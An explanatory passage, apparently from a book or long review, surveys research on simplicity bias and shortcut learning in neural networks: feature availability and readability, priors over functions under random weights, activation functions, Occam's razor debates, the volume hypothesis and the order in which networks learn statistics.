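These directions are in the output of a ResNet-50, not in the pixels. That network had already learned from ImageNet to turn photographs into useful features, so the experiment shows which of those features a small network uses. It doesn't show why water might be easier than a gull to extract from a photograph. The same limit would apply to a test on text that used sentence features from a pretrained language model.

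## How easily a network can extract a feature

We can test whether water is easier than a gull to extract from a photograph by examining a network before training. Even with random weights, a network turns a photograph into thousands of numbers, and some features are easier to read from those numbers than others. Hermann and Lampinen (*What shapes feature representations?*, 2020) found that when two features predict the label equally well, networks favour the one that was easier to read before training.

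### Reading features from an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen drew 100,000 images of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. They passed some of these through untrained versions of two image networks, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, and trained a linear classifier to identify the colour, shape or texture from the upper layers. In both, colour was the most readable, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these features always went together, so that either one gave the label. After training, colour was much more readable than shape, and shape was more readable than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the neglected feature had become less readable than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

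A second experiment used strings of 32 bits to test whether a network would prefer an easy feature to a more predictive hard one. Half the bits carried a feature that a linear classifier could read, and the other half carried a parity-like feature with a predictivity of 90%. A small network trained on 256 examples preferred the easy feature even when its predictivity was only 80%. When the easy feature was less predictive than that, the network relied on the hard feature, which shows that it was able to learn it.

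Readability is measured separately from the network's final choice of feature, so it can be used to predict that choice. But researchers still have to specify the features, because the linear classifier needs labels for colour or shape. The order of readability also depends on the images. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture rather than shape, the reverse of the order in these drawings, so neither feature is simpler in general.

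### Amplification and nesting

Readability is a sign of availability, or ease of extraction. To control availability and predictivity separately, Hermann and colleagues built datasets from two hidden numbers, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. For an example with label $y$, which is 1 or −1, each number follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_i$ and variance 1. The best cut for either number is at zero, so its predictivity is

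$$\rho_i=\Pr[\mathrm{sign}(z_i)=y]=\Phi(\mu_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A predictivity of 0.9 requires class means 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, and a predictivity of 0.85 requires 1.04.

The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is the longer list

$$x=F_{\eta_s}(\alpha_s w_s z_s)+F_{\eta_c}(\alpha_c w_c z_c),$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. Availability depends on two settings:

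- Amplification, $\alpha$, is the scale of a feature in the input. It covers both larger values and repetition, since copying a number into four inputs doubles the length of its contribution. The sea, which fills thousands of pixels, would have a high amplification.
- Nesting, $\eta$, is the number of random non-linear layers, $F_\eta$, through which the feature passes before it reaches the input. A network has to undo these layers to recover the feature.

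### Measuring shortcut bias

When both features are noisy, even the best possible classifier makes some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how much further a network goes. They test it on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ and compare its predictions $\hat y$ with each feature. Written for predictions of 1 or −1, its reliance on the shortcut is

$$R=\frac1n\left(\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right),$$

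which is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

In most of their experiments, the two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If their predictivities are 0.85 and 0.9, the optimal classifier gives the shortcut about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature and has a reliance of about −0.7. A network that followed both features equally often would have a reliance of 0, and so a bias of about 0.7. A positive bias therefore means that a network uses the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but not necessarily that it prefers the shortcut to the core feature.

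Li and colleagues instead measure the bias with pairs of examples. For waterbirds, suppose the network gives the same label to a fraction $p$ of pairs that show the same kind of bird on different backgrounds, and to a fraction $q$ of pairs that show different kinds of bird on the same background. The bias is $(1-p+q)/2$, which is 0 for a perfect classifier and 1 for one that uses only the background. This measure does not need an optimal classifier, but it counts every use of the background as an error, even where the background would improve accuracy.

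Li and colleagues found that adding random noise to the images in their two-class Colored MNIST increased the bias and that training with smaller batches reduced it. Changing the batch size does not change the images, so the bias depends on the training method as well as on the features.

### When availability outweighs predictivity

Hermann and colleagues trained each network on 3,200 examples, each a list of 100 numbers, and averaged the results over ten runs. Their standard network had eight layers of 128 units, and the core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks favoured whichever feature had the higher amplification. If the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive.

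Deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut in a test where it had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature. Non-linear networks were also more biased than linear ones, and a single non-linear hidden layer was enough to produce the effect. In a separate experiment with equal amplification, networks preferred a feature with no nesting to a deeply nested one. All these networks were trained with squared error, so the fading gradient of cross-entropy cannot be the cause of these biases.

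The linear networks showed little bias because a linear model can cancel the amplification by giving the larger feature a smaller weight. With squared error and enough training, it makes the same predictions whatever the scale. Puli and colleagues' linear model did rely heavily on an amplified shortcut, but cross-entropy pushed it towards small weights, and it could memorise exceptions through its noise inputs. The inputs in Hermann and colleagues' linear experiments contained only the two features.

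The theory behind these results uses the neural tangent kernel of a wide network with one hidden layer, and assumes that examples of the same class are close together. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs that the network learns independently of other patterns, at a speed set by its eigenvalue. For a linear network, the kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, so rescaling a feature changes the size of the predictions but not their pattern.

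For a network with the common activation function $\max(0,\cdot)$, Hermann and colleagues approximate the kernel by a quadratic function and find two eigenfunctions. Rescaling a feature changes the mixture of the two, so the pattern of predictions changes as well. They prove that the network is more sensitive to rescaling the shortcut than the core feature when

$$\alpha_s\mu_s>\alpha_c\mu_c.$$

With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, this happens once the shortcut is amplified more than 1.24 times as much as the core feature. Like Qiu and colleagues' formula for parities, the condition gives the availability needed to offset a given loss of predictivity.

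However, the effect in the theorem is tiny. The network's sensitivities to the two features first differ at the ninth derivative. Suppose both features start with the same value of $\alpha\mu$ and the amplification of one doubles. By the paper's formulas, the alignment between the old and new predictions is then about 0.9999998, where 1 would mean no change in pattern. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but cannot explain the large biases in the experiments.

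### The size of the background

Amplification has no exact counterpart in a photograph, so Hermann and colleagues tested a feature's footprint, the number of pixels it covers. They drew a circle whose colour carried the shortcut feature and a square whose colour carried the core feature, and made the circle up to five times as large as the square. When the two colours were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. With the circle four times as large as the square, the bias remained even when the circle was less predictive.

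They then resampled Waterbirds to hold the bird's predictivity at 99% while varying the background's. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on 1,200 photographs. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched photographs fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would.

Next, they changed the photographs, training at least 500 networks for each kind of change. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background, turning the background grey, blurring it and adding noise each made networks rely more on the bird. A pretrained ResNet-50 with a new final layer showed a similar pattern.

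These experiments support the idea that footprint affects availability, but they do not isolate its effect. A larger bird covers more of the picture, but it also shows more detail. Heavy noise and missing patches remove information about the scene, which lowers the background's predictivity as well as its availability. The comparison with an optimal classifier also presumably assumes that the classifier can identify every bird. A network trained on 1,200 photographs cannot do that, so the background may be the more predictive feature for that network.

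### Complexity inside an ImageNet network

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, begin with the features that a trained network already has. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and recorded the 2,048 outputs of its last hidden layer for each training image. They then found 10,000 directions that could be added together in positive amounts to rebuild these outputs. They treat each direction as a feature, and the amount $z$ of it in an image as the feature's value. The rebuilt outputs led to the same prediction as the originals more than 99% of the time.

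To measure complexity, Fel and colleagues find out how early in the network a simple decoder can read each feature. Ordinary information theory cannot show this. Encrypting a photograph of a gull keeps all the information about the gull, although no simple decoder could find it. V-information counts only the information that a decoder from a limited family, V, can use. For linear decoders it works out as the variance of $z$ multiplied by $R^2_\ell$, the share of that variance that the best decoder can predict from layer $\ell$. The complexity of a feature is

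$$K(z)=1-\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(z)\,R^2_\ell,$$

where $n$ is the number of layers. In a network with ten layers, a feature with variance 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.9 in every layer has a complexity of 0.1. If the decoder can read the feature only from the last layer, its complexity is 0.91.

The simplest groups of features included sky, sea, grass and blurred backgrounds, while the most complex included ears, whiskers and insect legs. Animal features were generally more complex. This is the most direct evidence so far that the sea behind a gull is simpler than the gull. Nobody had to choose the features beforehand, and people named the groups only afterwards, by looking at images that represented them.

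Complex features also tended to appear later in training. Complexity had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with a score for how late a linear decoder could read a feature, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in learning time. Fel and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the average size of its contribution to the network's score for a class. After one pass through the training data, importance had no clear relation to complexity. After 90 passes, simpler features were generally more important.

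It is less clear whether a network relies on a feature such as the sea because it is simple, or whether the feature scores as simple because the network relies on it. The top 1% of features by importance became simpler during training, as the network came to compute them in earlier layers. Part of the link could also come from how complexity and importance are calculated. A feature whose value varies widely has a lower complexity by definition, and its larger values also tend to raise its importance. Fel and colleagues say that the variance is typically around 1 or less, which would limit this effect without ruling it out.

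The network also used the complex features. Each contributed little, but performance fell noticeably when Fel and colleagues removed them, starting with the most complex. The network was therefore far from showing extreme simplicity bias.

How a trained network stores features may also affect which ones a search finds. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report both the value of one bit in a string and the parity of four others. It reported both perfectly on new strings, but the single bit accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. Training on the parity first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A search for directions that rebuild a network's outputs will therefore probably favour easy features, even where the network uses hard ones just as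 much.

### Shortcuts as the kernel's top eigenfunctions

Fel and colleagues' score says nothing about a particular labelling task. Lim and colleagues measure availability for a task by comparing a feature with the kernel. Let $g$ list the label, 1 or −1, that the feature alone would give each photograph, and let $K$ be the kernel matrix for those photographs. The feature's availability is

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^{\top}Kg}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

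where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the overall size of the matrix. This value is high when $g$ lies mostly along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, which the network learns fastest. With a fixed kernel and squared error, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is here the step size and $t$ the training time. For linear networks and clustered data, Lim and colleagues prove that larger clusters lead to larger eigenvalues. In Waterbirds, the largest clusters are the birds on their expected backgrounds.

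The measure works well in some cases. When Lim and colleagues added a patch to handwritten digits as a shortcut, the patch became more available as they enlarged it from one pixel to 7 by 7 pixels, in line with the footprint experiments. They also tested photographs of dogs and cats in which most cats were dark and most dogs were light. In a ResNet-18 with random starting weights, colour was more available than the true label both early and late in training, and the network relied on colour. In a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, the true label was more available and the network relied on that instead.

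The evidence from Waterbirds is weaker. Lim and colleagues first looked at the predictions of a trained network, which labelled most waterbirds on land as landbirds but got most landbirds on water right. They therefore defined the shortcut label as "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. Its availability was slightly higher than the true label's, by 0.015 to 0.018 depending on the loss. But they had based the shortcut label on the network's predictions, so the result does not independently predict the network's behaviour. The two labels also differ on only 1.3% of the training photographs, or about six of the 500 that Lim and colleagues used to calculate availability.

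The measure can fail altogether when there are several shortcuts. Lim and colleagues made the birds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. Its final predictions matched the background more closely than the bird, yet the background had lower availability than the true label throughout training. The network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, which was right for 78% of the training photographs. That made "always landbird" a shortcut too, and the true label resembles it more than the background does. The true label therefore seemed highly available, although the network had not yet learned to recognise birds.

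The measure also fails to separate availability from predictivity, as the concept was meant to do. When Lim and colleagues made a shortcut agree with the true label more often, its measured availability rose. They calculate the kernel from the network as it trains, so the rise may come from the kernel gradually adapting to the labels.

### No single formula

*Sometimes less is more* says that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity, and suggests that the rival measures of simplicity probably agree in practice, except on carefully constructed functions. The Waterbirds photographs with smaller birds are a partly artificial counterexample. For these photographs, footprint correctly predicts that a network will rely more on the background, while alignment with the kernel ranks the background below the true label.

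The area a feature covers cannot fully explain how easily a network extracts it either. Turning a background grey leaves its size unchanged but makes networks rely on it less. The metal token that revealed which hospital an X-ray came from covers very few pixels, so judging by size alone, it should have been hard to use. Position may matter too. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes a set of ImageNet photographs with strong spurious cues, which the set's creators attributed to the objects being small and off-centre.

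V-information can be measured on ordinary photographs, but the scores depend on the trained network and the method used to find features. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might find features with different properties. The sea is a simple feature for a network trained to classify a thousand kinds of object, but it may not be simple for a network trained on Waterbirds from random weights. Measuring how easily the same features can be extracted from an untrained network would remove the effect of training on the scores, but the features themselves would still come from the trained network.

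Fel and colleagues studied only images, and footprint is little help with one-word shortcuts in text, such as "never". Readability at the start of training would be easier to apply to text. A linear classifier could probably detect "never" from the outputs of an untrained language model far more easily than a contradiction between two sentences.

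## The probability of a function under random weights

An untrained network already gives an output for every input, so it computes a function, though usually a useless one. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, proposed drawing a network's weights at random many times and counting how often each function appears. They found that simple functions appear far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. If simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights, training is likely to end at one of them, whatever the details of gradient descent.

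### Sampling small networks

Counting works only if the same function turns up more than once, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a tiny network with 7 input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output bit. Seven bits give $2^7=128$ inputs, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. The network can express almost all of them. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of ten billion networks would almost certainly not contain the same one twice.

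In the actual sample, some functions appeared again and again. The probability of the $r$th most common function was close to

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{128\ln 2\cdot r},$$

which gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. If the formula holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although a sample of ten billion can confirm only about eight of these. Drawing the weights from other distributions made little difference.

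### Kolmogorov complexity and Lempel-Ziv complexity

The common functions had low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A function of 7 bits becomes a string when one lists its 128 outputs in a fixed order. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it with Lempel-Ziv compression. This method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each of which is the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. For a string $x$ of $n$ bits, the complexity is

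$$K(x)=\frac{\log_2 n}{2}\big[N(x)+N(x^{\text{rev}})\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of words and $x^{\text{rev}}$ is the string read backwards. Strings of only zeros or only ones get the value $\log_2 n$.

With 128 outputs, each word adds 7 to the complexity. If the inputs are in numerical order, a function that returns the last bit of its input produces the string 010101…, which splits into three words ("0", "1" and everything else), so its complexity is 21. A typical random string of the same length has a complexity well over 100.

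The theory behind the proposal is an upper limit on the probability of a function $f$ under random weights:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. The reason is that a common function always has a short description. If a function has a probability of 1 in 1,000, at most 1,000 functions can be as common as that. To identify it, one can describe the network and then give the function's place in the list of most common functions, which takes about 10 bits. The description of the network costs the same for every function. A function that has only long descriptions must therefore be rare.

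However, the limit does not prove that networks are biased, because it would also hold for a network that produced all functions equally often. The evidence for the bias comes from the samples, in which every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest Boolean formula or by quantities related to sensitivity.

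They also tested a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, treating each list of 1,000 predicted labels as a function. The probability of each function is too small to estimate by counting how often it appears, so they used a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights. They measured complexity as Arpit and colleagues had, by how many images lie close to a decision boundary. Across 250 random networks, the more probable labellings were again simpler.

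### How the bias combines with data

Training data rule out most functions, and the bias affects which of the remaining ones a network finds. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, describe this with Bayes' rule. The prior $P(f)$ is the probability of a function under random weights. If the network trains until it fits a training set $S$ perfectly, then

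$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

for every function that fits $S$, and zero for every other function. Here $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of the functions that fit.

The strength of the bias matters because complex functions outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. If the probability of each one falls like $2^{-\alpha K}$, their combined probability scales like $2^{(1-\alpha)K}$. At $\alpha=1$ the two effects cancel, and a random network is equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. With a slightly weaker bias of $\alpha=0.9$, a level 100 bits higher is about 1,000 times more likely, so most random networks compute complex functions.

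To test this, Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by using tanh activations and increasing $\sigma_w$, the spread of the random weights. A large spread pushes a deep tanh network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs get almost unrelated outputs. Increasing $\sigma_w$ has little effect with the ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so larger weights mostly rescale the network's output without changing its sign.

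Ten-layer networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit each training set. When $\sigma_w$ was 1, the prior was nearly flat across levels of complexity, and the networks usually learned a function simpler than the target. When $\sigma_w$ was 8, they usually learned a function more complex than the target, and they made many more mistakes on simple targets than the networks with $\sigma_w=1$. Both did badly on very complex targets. Even at $\sigma_w=8$, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function, but this did not offset the number of complex functions.

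Mingard and colleagues could also predict the complexity of the learned functions without training a network. They multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by the chance that a good function at that level fits the data:

$$P(K\mid S)\propto P(K)\,\big(1-\epsilon(K)\big)^m,$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples and $\epsilon(K)$ is the error rate of the best functions with complexity $K$. A function that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of fitting 10 random examples but only a 4% chance of fitting 64. The data therefore count against functions that are too simple, and the prior stops the many complex functions from taking over. The predictions matched the main trends in networks trained with a variant of stochastic gradient descent.

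The image experiments used fully connected tanh networks with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger weights or more layers raised the test error on both datasets. On MNIST, random ten-layer networks produced more complex labellings when $\sigma_w$ was 2 than when it was 1. When Mingard and colleagues made the target more complex by corrupting 25% or 50% of the training labels, the network with the stronger bias lost much of its advantage.

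These results fit the theory, but they are a weaker test of it than the Boolean results. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the data term for networks of this size, so they had no numerical prediction to compare with the results. Larger starting weights also change how gradient descent proceeds, which could account for some of the extra error.

### Activation functions as a cause

If the bias exists before training, gradient descent cannot be its only source. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) agree in *Neural Redshift*, but they deny that neural networks in general prefer simple functions and attribute the preference to particular components.

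"Neural Redshift: Random Networks are not Random Functions" took random networks with two inputs, calculated each network's output at every point of a grid, and treated the result as a greyscale image. It measured the image's complexity by its average frequency, by the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures largely agreed. ReLU networks produced simple images at every depth and weight size tested. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations produced much more complex images as depth or weights increased.

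Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer to a standard mean and variance, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity even with ReLU. Network width had no effect.

Teney and colleagues then trained networks on sums of whole numbers, where the label depended on the remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label change more often as the sum grows. A ReLU network learned the rule only for 10. For 7 and 4 it could fit the training examples but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three rules when the input to each activation function was multiplied by a constant. The harder rules needed larger constants.

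They used the same constant to test shortcuts. Each image contained a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and the network had to predict a number proportional to both the digit and the colour's intensity. With small constants, networks relied on the colour. They did best on the digit at an intermediate value, and worse at larger ones. This is direct evidence that a network's preferred complexity affects which feature it uses. But the constant also rescales the gradients that reach the weights, so it may have changed how quickly the network learned each feature.

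*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* learns the shape of the activation function from data. The method stores the function's value at about 50 points between −5 and 5 and joins them with straight lines. An inner loop trains a network with this activation function, and an outer loop adjusts the function to reduce the network's error on held-out data. Each round starts with newly initialized weights so that the function also works for new networks.

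On standard image classification datasets, the learned activation functions were barely better than ReLU. Starting from ReLU, the method arrived at something close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. The learned activation functions helped much more when the network had to predict the class number of the same images as a quantity. They also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets. The improved networks generally computed more complex functions.

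ReLU's bias may still be harmful on images despite its success there, because held-out images from the same source contain the same shortcuts. In separate shortcut tasks, different learned activations led networks to use different image features. The outer loop can learn such a preference only if one feature gives a lower error than the other on its held-out data. If a digit and a photograph always indicate the same label, the error is the same whichever the network uses.

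### The dispute over Occam's razor

Valle Pérez and colleagues and Mingard and colleagues both use the bias to explain why networks generalise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that this explanation has a gap. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and classical learning theory supports a version of it with theorems about classes of functions. For example, if a learner chooses from a list of 1,000 functions and finds one that fits 1,000 random examples perfectly, that function's error on new examples is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, whatever the source of the data.

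The guarantee depends on the length of the list, not on the simplicity of its functions, so a list of 1,000 complicated functions would give the same guarantee as a list of 1,000 simple ones. Large networks can fit even random labels, so the list of functions they can represent is far too long for such a theorem to help. The newer explanations instead appeal to the simplicity of the individual function a network finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues say they know of no comparable theorem connecting this kind of simplicity to generalisation. They add that whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it.

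Valle Pérez and colleagues' paper contains a possible reply, in the form of a bound on the error $\epsilon$ of a function drawn from those that fit the training set, in proportion to their prior probabilities:

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. They calculated it for a convolutional network trained on 10,000 images sorted into two classes. On MNIST the bound was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 48.5%, barely below the 50% expected from guessing, and the actual error was 32.0%. By this formula, the MNIST bound implies that a random network would give all 10,000 correct labels with a probability of roughly $10^{-600}$, compared with about $10^{-3010}$ for coin flips.

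Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that bounds of this family are tight only when the data suit the prior, which is an assumption about the problem. The assumption is at least testable, because one can estimate $P(S)$ from the training set. But simplicity does not appear in the bound, which would be just as tight if random networks favoured some family of complicated functions and the correct labels came from that family. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a suitable prior leads to good generalisation, but does not explain why a preference for simplicity should be suitable.

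The bound also assumes that training picks functions roughly in proportion to their probability under random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that this held well for the 7-bit network, but they used two modified training methods because ordinary stochastic gradient descent did not reach zero training error.

Mingard and colleagues defend their explanation mainly by showing experimentally that weakening the bias made generalisation worse on simple targets. They accept that all learners perform equally well when averaged over all possible targets, so their explanation requires real data to be simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that real data may be simple partly because of how people collect and organise it. Shortcuts can enter a dataset in the same way. Contrary to Occam's razor, *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions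 to problems that have long proved hard to solve, because such solutions probably rely on superficial features.

### Do good solutions fill most of weight space?

The volume hypothesis, a related proposal that does not involve simplicity, holds that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tries to reconcile two earlier tests with opposite results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples, and these networks did worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and found that typical weight settings that fitted the data often did as well as trained networks or better.

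Pakman and colleagues studied training sets between these sizes. They restricted each weight to 1 or −1, so that measuring volume meant counting networks. Even their smallest network had about 76,000 weights, too many to try every combination, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids pairs of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They estimated how many networks have each pair of accuracies from how strongly the walk had to avoid that pair. For the smallest network, the following table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training data with the accuracy reached by gradient descent.

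| Dataset | Training examples | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

With ten classes, guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the architecture alone accounts for much of the accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that its advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. The MNIST results support this less clearly when the methods are compared by the ratio of their errors instead of the gap in accuracy. The typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times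 as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

Pakman and colleagues agree with the defenders of simplicity bias that simplicity is fundamental, and think good solutions fill a large volume because they are simple. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data. For example, a network that relies on the sea can be a good solution for one set of test photographs and a bad one for another. Generalising well therefore cannot be a property of weight space alone, although the probability of a function under random weights can.

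### Comparing a bird classifier with a background classifier

The probability applies to a whole function, not to the individual features it uses. On Waterbirds, a function that uses only the background gets about 240 of the 4,795 training photographs wrong, so Bayes' rule gives it zero probability after training to a perfect fit. The relevant comparison is between functions that recognise birds and functions that use the background and memorise the exceptions. There are many of each kind, and nobody has measured their combined probabilities.

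Lempel-Ziv complexity cannot settle the comparison, because it is calculated from a list of outputs in a chosen order. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the choice has a negligible effect if the order is simple, such as the numerical order of 7-bit inputs. Even in numerical order, the function that returns the last bit has a complexity of 21, compared with 28 for the function that returns the second-to-last bit, although the input bits are interchangeable in a fully connected random network.

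Photographs have no natural order. If one lists the Waterbirds photographs with all the land backgrounds first, the background classifier outputs a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, which is almost as simple as a string can be. Listing all the landbirds first does the same for the bird classifier, so whichever feature determines the order will look simpler.

The Gaussian process avoids this problem because its estimate for a list of labels does not depend on their order. Roughly, a labelling is more probable when it lies along the strong directions of the network's kernel, much as in Lim and colleagues' measure of availability. One could label every photograph once by bird and once by background and compare the two probabilities before training, though someone would still have to name both features first. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied the estimate to labellings produced by random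 networks and to correct and corrupted labels, but did not use it to compare two features.

Teney and colleagues generated sequences of 100 tokens, or pieces of words, from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2. The sequences were fairly repetitive. Replacing the usual activation function with ReLU made them more repetitive, while tanh or sine made them less so. The experiment measured the complexity of the generated text, but it did not measure how likely random weights are to produce a classifier that relies on the word "never", or one that recognises a contradiction.

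## Low-order statistics before high-order statistics

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, define simplicity by the data rather than by which functions a network with random weights is likely to compute. They conjecture that a network trained with stochastic gradient descent first classifies its inputs by low-order statistics, such as averages, and uses higher-order statistics only later. They call this the distributional simplicity bias.

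The order of a statistic is the number of inputs it combines. For pixels $x_1, x_2, \dots$ it works as follows.

- First-order: the average of one pixel, $\mu_i=\mathbb{E}[x_i]$.
- Second-order: the covariance of two pixels, $\mathbb{E}[(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)]$.
- Third-order: the same average for three pixels, $\mathbb{E}[(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)(x_k-\mu_k)]$.

From the fourth order on, researchers usually subtract what the lower orders account for and call the remainder a cumulant. In a Gaussian (normal) distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero.

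Suppose an image has three pixels, each light (1) or dark (−1) half the time. In one class, the pixels are independent. In the other, the only patterns are light-light-light and the three patterns with one light and two dark pixels, all equally common. In both classes, every pixel averages 0 and every pair of pixels has a covariance of 0. But the product of all three pixels averages 0 in the first class and is always 1 in the second, so only a third-order statistic separates the classes. This product is the parity of three bits, which is also hard to learn by gradient descent.

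Waterbird photographs probably have bluer pixels on average than landbird photographs, which is a first-order difference. The similarity of neighbouring pixels is a second-order statistic. A gull's outline depends largely on higher-order statistics, because an edge is an arrangement of many pixels.

### A single neuron

Refinetti and colleagues first worked out the order of learning for one neuron. The two classes fill two rectangles in a plane, all the other inputs are random noise, and a straight line can separate the classes perfectly. The neuron's output depends on $\lambda=\sum_j w_jx_j/\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of inputs. Expanding the gradient in powers of $\lambda$ gives terms such as $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^k x_i]$. Since $\lambda$ is a weighted sum of inputs, such a term averages products of $k+1$ inputs. When $\lambda$ is small, the terms with large $k$ are small.

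The neuron's weights therefore first line up with $m$, the difference between the two class averages. They then turn towards $\Sigma^{-1}m$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. This turn gives less weight to directions in which each class is widely spread. Finally, a correction from the fourth-order cumulant moves the weights towards the perfect boundary.

The boundary is a straight line at every stage, so the number of straight pieces in it would always be one. The neuron learns to use more of the data's structure without computing a more complicated kind of function.

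### Training on imitation photographs

The calculation does not carry over even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues tested larger networks by experiment. They made imitations of the CIFAR-10 training set, trained a ResNet-18 on each from the same starting weights, and measured its accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared these accuracies with that of a network trained on the real photographs.

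| Training images | What they preserve | Steps for which accuracy matched |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from one Gaussian per class | Averages and covariances only | About 50 |
| Images from one generative network (WGAN) per class | Also some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | More realistic higher-order structure | About 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, then, the network learned nothing useful from the real photographs that it could not have learned from coloured noise with the same averages and covariances. This stage is short, since 50 steps with batches of 128 images cover about an eighth of the training set. At that batch size, 2,000 steps make up about five of the 200 passes in a full run.

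The pattern also appeared in a fully connected network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet followed it faster, which suggests that random starting weights alone don't explain the pattern. Such weights average over many pixels, which might have favoured low-order statistics.

The experiment separates the first two orders from the rest, but not the third from the fourth. No distribution has a nonzero third-order cumulant and zeros at every higher order, so an imitation cannot stop exactly at order three, and the experiment instead uses generative networks to produce increasingly realistic images. Refinetti and colleagues note that their two sets of generated images probably already differ from CIFAR-10 at the third or fourth order. The accuracies still stayed close for a long time, which suggests that the networks used only part of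 the information at those orders.

### Editing one class to resemble another

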